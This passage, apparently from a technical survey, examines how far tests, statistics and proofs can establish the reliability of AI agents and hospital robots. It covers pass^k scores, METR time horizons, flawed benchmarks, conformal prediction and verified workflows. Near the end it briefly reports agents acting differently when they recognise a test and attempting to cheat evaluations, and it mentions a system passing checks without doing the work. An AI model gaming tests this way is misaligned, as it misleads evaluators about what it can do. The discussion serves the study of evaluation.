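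Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before the test, every failure rate $\lambda$ seems equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives $\lambda$ the probability density $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability of a further $s$ hours without a failure is

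$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 99% chance that the next ten hours will also be free of failures, but only a 50% chance for the next thousand. A hospital could learn enough from such a test to trust its robot for one shift, but not for a year. Someone who already had strong reasons to expect a tiny failure rate would calculate higher chances, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, which would need their own support.

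*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes similar calculations for self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because it requires observing nearly a hundred deaths. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the injury rate is no worse. Road tests can therefore establish the rates of common failures long before the rates of fatal ones.

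### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators of language-model agents often run each task several times and report two scores. Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the probability that all of them do. Pass@$k$ is relevant if somebody can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. An airline whose agent changes customers' bookings cares more about pass^$k$, because every attempt has consequences.

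An agent's success rate on a single try can be much higher than its rate of succeeding on every one of several tries. τ-bench, a test from 2024, has agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop's tasks on a single try, but only 25% on all eight tries.

If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. The agent did much better because its failures clustered in particular tasks. If the agent completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then pass^$k$ is the average of $p_i^k$ over the tasks. This average is never lower than the $k$-th power of the average $p_i$, and the gap widens as the tasks differ more in difficulty.

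The two scores don't show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks and completes each of the others 48% of the time would score 61% and 25%. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 58% of the tasks and a 21% chance of completing each of the rest would get the same scores. An operator could rely on the first agent for a quarter of the work, once it was clear which quarter, but there is no task that the second agent always completes.

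*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluator METR, reports that failures by an agent built on GPT-5 clustered on particular tasks. Among software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This clustering also affects how much a tester learns from repeating a task. Suppose an evaluator draws $T$ tasks at random and runs each one $K$ times. The variance of the measured success rate is

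$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{T} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{TK}.$$

Repeats reduce only the second term. If an agent has GPT-5's pattern and succeeds half the time on the mixed third, running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 7.1 percentage points. Running those tasks 100 times each, or 5,000 runs in total, reduces it only to 5.8 points, while running 100 different tasks once each reduces it to 5.0.

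The same caution applies to the $3/n$ rule. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks 60 times each and never fails. Those 3,000 runs support a claim of about 99.9% reliability for a random run of one of those 50 tasks. For new tasks from the same source, they support a claim of only about 94%, because the agent could fail every time on up to 6% of such tasks.

### Repeats, rewordings and faults

Rabanser and colleagues repeatedly tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times in its original form. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the names and formats that the agents' tools used, and made tools fail with probability 0.2.

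To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues took each task's success rate $\hat{p}$ over the five runs and averaged $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models had been set to choose their most likely output every time where the software allowed it. Results could still vary, partly because the order of additions on a busy server affects rounding, as it does in verified neural networks.

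The agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Many had more trouble with reworded instructions, even when the meaning was the same. For example, an airline's agent might handle "cancel my booking" correctly but get "I no longer want this flight" wrong.

The study also asked the agents how confident they were after each task. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that they succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which they report 80% confidence. But confidence reports help a user decide which results to check only if they are higher for successes than for failures. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it reports the same confidence for both. Agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it has got worse in some of the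 newest models.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This finding partly reflects how they define consistency. If an old model always fails a task and a new one completes it half the time, the new model is more useful but counts as less consistent. Pass^5 measures how often all five attempts succeed, so it cannot fall when an agent gets better at every task.

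Five repeats are also too few to show high reliability on any one task. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five runs. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so if an agent completes 80% of them, the 95% margin of error on its estimated success rate for similar tasks could be as large as 15 percentage points either way.

### Easy questions, asked many times

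*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used simpler tasks and newer models. Its 544 questions include, for example, how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change, for example, the names or the order of clauses. The models answered each question six times, without tools.

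From $c$ correct answers out of six, one can estimate pass^4 by counting the groups of four answers that are all correct:

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}4 = \binom{c}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A question answered correctly five times out of six scores $5/15$, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying its four questions' scores, which estimates the probability that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct. One wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

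The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the family score. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would have a family score of $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%. The actual average is higher, so even the best models' errors cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

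These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. Even on those questions, 90.8% of the human answers were right, and all four people were right on only 63% of the questions. Each person answered each question once, so the study didn't measure how consistent people would be over repeated attempts.

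The results also don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam is probably harder than a random sample of easy questions. Because the models had no tools and gave a single answer, the results provide little evidence about agents that work over many steps, where one early misreading can ruin all the later steps.

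### Time horizons

METR measures agents on longer work by asking how long a task they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and uses the typical time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. In METR's description (2026) of the statistical model, an agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

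where $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines with length. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work on its own.

According to a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, the horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run but has grown faster recently, about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But few employers would give an agent a task it fails half the time, unless failures were easy to notice and fix.

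The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). The gap is smaller in *BRIDGE* (2026), where the best models reached about two hours at 50% and 40 minutes at 80%. *BRIDGE* infers the length of tasks from how models perform on them.

One can extend the curve to any success rate. GPT-5's two figures imply $\beta \approx 0.81$, which gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR explains in its January note that it does not report 99% horizons because the curve has only two parameters, so results on hard tasks affect where the 80% and 99% points fall. An improvement on the hardest tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

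Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. Under the $3/n$ rule, showing 99% reliability likewise takes 300 runs without a failure. The proportion of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Many of the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people on them accurately.

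The shape of the curve is another source of error. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Where difficulty barely changes, a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this range, so its exact value is not very informative.

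Estimates of long time horizons were uncertain because there were few long tasks to test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took eight hours or more, according to its announcement of the set (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Those counts describe its reliability on long tasks better than the time horizon does.

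The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do.

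### When a test stops being evidence about use

All the error margins above assume that the test marks results correctly and that real use resembles the test, and either assumption can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because an earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' success rates markedly. It also made the agents look better calibrated, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

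Repeating a task doesn't expose a faulty answer key, because the key marks the same correct answer wrong every time, so somebody has to examine the task itself. Kelly and colleagues did this and discarded 115 of the 251 families that had passed their test with human volunteers, because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or problems with the automatic marking. They then had another model review the remaining wrong answers, and it judged about 3% of them to be possibly correct. Those make up 0.3% of all answers, which is three times the failure rate that a claim of 99.9% reliability allows.

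A test can also contain the wrong mixture of tasks. Suppose the hospital robot completes 95% of deliveries on the ground floor and 60% of those that need the lift. A test with equal numbers of each would show a completion rate of 77.5%. If nine in ten real deliveries need the lift, the robot will complete 63.5% of all deliveries. The hospital can correct for this if it recorded results for the two kinds separately, but it can't correct for a kind of delivery that the test left out.

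A software agent's test results can differ from its reliability in real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular code base. Automatic scoring makes a task easy to use in training too, so developers may improve their models most on tasks that resemble the tests. Test data can also be more predictable than real data, which allowed the fast database in the previous section to pass its checks without storing the values. Tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are, because designers usually prefer tasks that current models fail.

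Comparisons with real work suggest that tests mostly overstate what agents can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that 80% horizons derived from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from another index into METR horizons. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work done at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

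A measured rate is also direct evidence only about the version of the agent that was tested, and a change to the model, its instructions or one of its tools creates a new version. The change may not be visible to testers. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their main tests, so they left the older model out. A tester who missed the switch would have published the new model's results under the old name. If an agent changes every month, its operator would need 3,000 new runs without a failure each month to keep supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability from tests alone.

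Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The time horizon that METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### What a test can reveal and a proof cannot

Despite these weaknesses, a test involves the actual agent and at least part of its actual surroundings, so it can reveal effects that nobody thought to describe. A world model for an airline's agent might include every booking, rule and refund, yet treat two wordings of the same request as the same event. A proof about that model would give the same success rate for both wordings. Rabanser and colleagues ran the agents and found that the success rates differed.

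People can also judge results for which nobody has a formal specification. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models came closer. A proof checker can't test whether an evaluation is useful to a researcher, but experts can recognise whether it is.

Test runs can also show that a world model is wrong. The first section's proof gave the delivery robot a 67% chance of success. If the hospital sees only 56 successes in 100 runs, it has good reason to doubt the model, because a robot that matched the model would have 56 or fewer successes less than 2% of the time. Logs of individual attempts can show where the error is. With the hospital's true probabilities, 100 deliveries involve about 290 attempts. About 44 of those ruin the parcel, while the model predicts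 29. Watching the attempts may also reveal the cause, such as a raised edge at the lift door that tips the tray.

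## What is guaranteed when the evidence comes from samples?

The hospital can also apply a theorem to its samples, as it did in the first section to claim a success rate of at least 43.7%. Similar theorems can cover simulated runs, determine when a robot should ask a person for help, or establish how much experience a learning program needs. Each depends on how the samples relate to later cases.

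### Simulating a model thousands of times

Statistical model checking runs a model of the agent and its surroundings many times with random outcomes, and counts the successes. Unlike exhaustive model checking, it doesn't have to store every state, so it can handle models that are far too large to enumerate. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model. To estimate the probability of success to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

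$$k \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,450. A margin of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the tools that do this in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They consider Hoeffding's formula sound but say it needs more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and needs only about 9,700 runs for the same margin. They also found that many tools use unsound formulas, usually because they assume the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a simulated robot fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and a tool tries it 50 times. About 95% of the time, the tool will see no failures. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval then gives an interval of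 zero width at 100%, which excludes the true success rate of 99.9%, so the interval is wrong about 95% of the time. A tool can also make a sound interval unsound by recalculating it after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough, because the results then influence when the sampling ends.

A simulator also needs a rule for when to end a run. If the task is to deliver a parcel *eventually*, a robot that has waited for a million steps might still succeed. Given a lower bound on the smallest transition probability in the model, a program can detect statistically that a run can no longer succeed, but it may have to store a large number of states to do so. Budde and colleagues instead rely on a feature of most published models, in which such a run ends in a single state that the tool can recognise.

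The guarantee applies only to the simulator. If the simulator uses the hospital's original estimates, 18,450 runs will very probably give a figure within one percentage point of 67%, but more runs can't reveal that the real rate is 56%.

### A robot that knows when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works from real examples and needs no world model. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to build KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

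A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option's confidence score is the probability that the model would answer a multiple-choice question with that option's letter. The scores don't have to be accurate, because the next step corrects for their errors.

In that step, called calibration, the researchers draw scenarios at random from the kind of work the robot will do, and a person marks the correct action in each. Suppose there are 19 scenarios and the target is 90% success. The software sets its threshold at the second lowest of the 19 scores that the model gave to the correct actions, say 0.12. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.12. If exactly one remains, it carries out that action. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks the correct one or stops the robot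 if the correct one is missing.

The threshold works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the old ones. If all 20 scores for correct actions are ranked, including the new one, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 places. The robot discards the correct action only if the new score is the lowest or second lowest, which happens with probability 2/20, or 10%. This holds whenever the 20 scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, as is the case when they are drawn independently from one workload.

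With $N$ scenarios and a maximum failure rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $(N+1)\epsilon$ rounded down. If $k$ is zero, there are too few scenarios to set a threshold. A 95% success target therefore needs at least 19 scenarios, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

Tasks with several steps are harder because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one example, whose score is the lowest score the model gave to the correct action at any step. They choose the threshold from these lowest scores and apply it at every step. A correct plan passes at every step exactly when its lowest score passes, so the 90% bound covers the whole task. Calibrating ten steps separately at 90% each would allow failure probabilities that add up to 100%, which leaves no bound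 on the whole task. The drawback of calibrating on whole tasks is a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often.

### One calibration set or the average of many

The 90% in this argument is an average over calibration sets as well as over new scenarios. With 19 calibration scenarios, about one set in twelve gives a threshold that keeps the correct action less than 80% of the time. A hospital that calibrates its robot once and uses the threshold for a year needs a bound for its own calibration set.

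The success rate that a random calibration set produces follows a known distribution, so the hospital can set a higher target in case its set is unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and required 99% confidence in the set. With those figures, a hospital that wants at least 85% success has to calibrate for about 89%. There is still a 1% chance that the set is unrepresentative enough to make the bound false, and the hospital cannot tell from the set itself whether this has happened.

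The measured rates of correct plans were close to the targets. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose correct plans 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The theorem assumes that every chosen action succeeds and that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. In a test with several steps and a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%.

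*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams and tested it on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, plans were correct 94.6% of the time for a 90% target and 96.6% of the time for a 95% target. The second figure is close to the expected value. Each calibration set had only 30 examples, so a 95% target requires setting the threshold at the lowest of the 30 scores, which gives an average of 30/31, or 96.8%.

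### Who does the work

These guarantees cover the robot together with a person who always answers correctly. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. When it took its highest-scoring option without asking, it planned correctly 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks. The robot that sorted food asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it planned correctly in 41%.

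A worse language model doesn't necessarily lower the guaranteed rate, because the robot makes up for it by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list whatever they were. It still planned correctly 87% of the time in the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of them. The success rate means little without the rate of help, because a model that gave every option the same score would ask every time and meet any target, with the person making all the decisions.

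In the multi-robot study, a separate test with teams of two robots shows how help rises with the target. Wang, He and Kantaros compared their method, in which the robots choose their actions in turn, with one in which a single model chooses for both robots at once:

| Language model | How the team chooses | Help rate at 80% target | Help rate at 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | In turn | 16% | 29% |
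| Llama 2 (7B) | Jointly | 62% | 88% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | In turn | 1.4% | 8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Jointly | 13.4% | 30% |

Each robot had 28 possible actions, so two robots had 784 joint options, and more options tended to mean more requests. These rates are per decision, so at 8%, a plan with 50 decisions would interrupt someone about four times.

Breaking up the mission can also reduce the need for help. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a person specifies the order of the sub-tasks in temporal logic and describes each one in ordinary language. A conventional planning program chooses the next sub-task, and the language model works out the actions. Suppose the robot must deliver a drink or an apple before it delivers a pen. If the robot is unsure how to deliver the drink, it requests another sub-task from the planning program,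 which assigns the apple instead. The robot requests help from a person only if there is no alternative sub-task.

People also make mistakes, and if the helper in the kitchen had chosen wrongly 5% of the time, up to three more tasks in every hundred would have failed. In a longer task, a wrong answer also puts the robot in a situation that calibration didn't cover, because every calibration example assumes the earlier steps were correct.

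### Learning a task from experience

A robot could instead learn how its surroundings work by trying things out. For some tasks, including those where later rewards count for less, theorems state how many trials a reinforcement learning program needs before its policy is probably close to the best possible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no such guarantee is possible for an open-ended goal such as "eventually reach the ward" without further assumptions.

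Suppose the robot is outside a locked ward with two buttons. One button opens the door and the other locks it permanently, but each press has only a small probability $p$ of doing anything. The robot doesn't know $p$, or which button is which. The best policy is to keep pressing the button that opens the door, which succeeds with probability 1, whereas a robot that presses only the other button never gets in.

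After $N$ presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is $(1-p)^N$. In that case the robot has learned nothing about which button is which. Any policy it adopts will succeed in one of the two possible hospitals exactly as often as it fails in the other, so it can't promise more than 50%. To find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, it therefore needs

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

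presses. For 95% confidence, that means 230 presses if $p$ is 1%, and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number of presses is enough for every hospital.

The same example also rules out guarantees for "never lock the door for good", which is a safety property. Yang and colleagues proved that a goal in linear temporal logic is learnable with this kind of guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety goals and for reaching a target in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

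A deadline removes the difficulty, because events too rare to learn about have little effect on the chance of success before the deadline. If the robot has only 100 presses and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button will open the door only 0.01% of the time. The wrong button is almost as good, so a robot that can't tell them apart still has a nearly optimal policy. But the guarantee covers only how close the policy is to the best one, and here even the best one nearly always fails.

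Developers often replace the goal with a reward that shrinks with each step, which also makes distant events unimportant. But this can change which policy is best. Suppose the reward for a delivery falls by 1% per step. A risky route that takes 10 steps and succeeds 70% of the time is worth 0.63, while a safe route that takes 60 steps and always succeeds is worth 0.55, so the learning program would learn to take the risky route. Alur and colleagues proved that no general method of translating goals into such rewards ensures that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the goal.

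Another way to get a guarantee is to assume something about the environment. In the example, 230 presses are enough if the hospital knows that $p$ is at least 1%. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee that requires more or fewer samples depending on how long a finite run takes to show the behaviour that an endless run would repeat. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which deals with several agents acting at once, covers tasks without a deadline by assuming that some strategy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. The delivery robot's task doesn't satisfy this assumption, since no strategy can deliver a broken parcel.

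Some guarantees hold only in the limit, not after any known finite number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that guesses the smallest transition probability and keeps lowering the guess. In stage $k$, the program assumes that no transition has a probability below $1/2^k$, and collects enough samples that, if that is true, its policy is within $1/2^k$ of the best with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy is optimal. But the program can't detect when it has reached that stage, so an operator who stops it gets a policy that may well be optimal but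 isn't guaranteed to be.

### What competence reveals about an agent's world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide range of long goals must encode the transition probabilities of its surroundings. A program can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent fully observes, where probabilities stay constant and every state is reachable from every other. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in a recovered probability $\hat P$ is then limited by

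$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together, and observes which it picks. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a version that is easy to follow. Take an action that succeeds with probability $p = 0.7$, and offer the agent a choice between exactly $r$ successes in 100 attempts and exactly $r+1$. The second outcome is more likely than the first by a factor of

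$$\frac{100-r}{r+1}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This factor is above 1 up to $r = 69$ and below 1 from $r = 70$. A perfect agent therefore switches its preference at $r = 70$, which shows that $p$ is between 70/101 and 71/101, or 69.3% and 70.3%. An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, so the error bound depends on $\delta$.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the assumptions. In a random world with 20 states, agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from agents that are good only at immediate goals, because even a perfect agent of that kind can make the same choices whatever the probabilities are.

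An engineer could use a recovered model to check a plan in advance, but the premise is hard to establish. Knowing that an agent achieves 95% of the best possible success rate requires knowing the best possible rate, which normally takes a world model. The recovered model may also leave out rare events altogether. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bound for an event with probability 0.1% is about 0.46 percentage points. If that event is the one that ruins the parcel, and the model omits it, a plan that repeats the action a thousand times will look much safer than it is.

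Lu and colleagues argue that the premise is also too demanding. They prove that if a policy bases its choices only on the present state and the goal, and falls short of the best, it can't keep any fixed $\delta$ below 1 for goals of every length. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 1% worse than the best at a sub-goal it must achieve 500 times in a row succeeds less than 1% as often as the best agent.

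They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For an event with probability 0.7, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, their error bound is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 6.7 from the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops.

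To decide whether the agent passes the test, the tester needs the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate. The test therefore shows where the agent's knowledge agrees with what the tester already knows. This is useful when a few steps decide the outcome, such as logging in or paying on a website, because the tester can measure those steps separately. The agents in the experiments were planning programs with models estimated from random walks, so the results don't show how many transitions a large neural network would pass.

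### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

A simulator draws every run from the same distribution, so statistical model checking meets its sampling assumption automatically, but the simulator may not match reality. Conformal prediction uses real cases, so the hospital has to ensure that later cases resemble them, and it may not notice when they don't. A calibration set collected during the day on weekdays leaves out the night shift, and a new version of the language model changes the scores even if the work stays the same.

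A small change in the workload weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. Suppose 95% of new tasks come from the old workload and 5% are of a new kind that nobody sampled. In the worst case the robot fails all of the new kind, so a 90% guarantee falls to $0.95 \times 0.9$, or 85.5%. The hospital could restore the 90% guarantee by calibrating for 94.7% on the old workload, but the robot would ask for help more often. If more than 10% of tasks are of the new kind, no threshold chosen from the old workload can restore the guarantee.

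Wang, He and Kantaros point to robust conformal prediction, which applies this idea more generally. It gives a bound that holds for every workload within a stated distance of the sampled one. The user has to choose that distance but can't tell from samples of the old workload how far the new one will be from it.

A more direct fix is to calibrate again. Ren and colleagues spent about four hours labelling 400 multi-step examples, and an hour and a half on single-step examples. A hospital could do this every month, or whenever it changes the language model. The robot would have no valid guarantee until the hospital had collected the new examples and used them to set a new threshold.

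The hospital also needs to notice that something has changed. If the guarantee is 90% and 20 of the next 100 tasks fail, the old bound is very doubtful, but by then the failures have happened. A rise in requests for help may give an earlier warning, since unfamiliar situations can make a language model less certain. But the model may be confident and wrong, and then the robot would go ahead without asking.

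Recovered world models have the same weakness, because the theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one world without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose the lamp above the ward door always turns green when the door unlocks. The robot can make every delivery without knowing whether the lamp controls the lock or is only an indicator. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the recovered model won't show whether the door will still open.

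## How far do guarantees reach for agents built on language models?

Suppose the hospital gives its robot a language model, which reads messages from nurses and decides what the robot does next. The policy is now a very large neural network. The control networks that Badings and colleagues certified have about 33,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GLM-4-9B, one of the smaller language models that researchers test as agents, has about 9 billion, roughly 270,000 times as many. Verifying a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) considers exhaustive verification infeasible at the scale of language models. Methods that prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image don't alter how a network classifies it, also scale poorly to larger networks.

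A faster verifier would solve only part of the problem. A drone's controller receives a few numbers, and a verifier can cover their range with a grid because nearby inputs lead to similar outputs. But a nurse's message can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, and two messages that differ only by the word "not" should lead to opposite actions. There is also no agreed model of the robot's new surroundings. Engineers can estimate how often a lift is full, but they can't list everything a nurse might reply, let alone give each reply a probability.

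Researchers have therefore tried to prove things about other parts of the system. A language model can write a short list of rules for a program to verify, as in the grid experiments of Arya and colleagues, but the agent's actions are then determined by the rules rather than the language model. If the language model itself chooses the actions, researchers can still prove theorems about the workflow around it, the code that screens its actions, or a statistical model of its past runs.

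### A proof about the workflow

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's workflow as a graph of steps. Each step has a written instruction for the language model and lists of the variables it reads and writes. A Lean program first checks the workflow's structure. For example, it rejects a workflow in which four searches run in parallel and no step collects their results, because later steps would try to read variables that exist only inside the branches.

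The next check concerns meaning. A language model reads each instruction and writes down what must be true before the step (its preconditions) and what should be true afterwards (its postconditions). Lean then proves that earlier steps supply everything each step needs. In one rejected workflow for repairing software, the step that had to verify a fix ran without the conversation history, so it had no access to the details of the fix.

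The proof rests on an assumption called LLMExec. If $\Pi$ is what holds before step $i$, and $v_i$ is the step, then

$$\Pi \models \mathit{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \mathrm{LLM}(v_i, \Pi)\ \text{ with }\ \Pi' \models \mathit{post}_i.$$

In words, whenever a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. The theorem therefore establishes that the steps fit together, but not how often they succeed. If the hospital's workflow has ten steps, and the language model meets each postcondition 95% of the time regardless of what happened in earlier steps, all ten steps succeed in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of runs. Lean would accept this workflow even with a much worse language model.

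To test whether the check is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks, then randomly picked three that passed and three that failed for each. Five other models tried 50 software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. They solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

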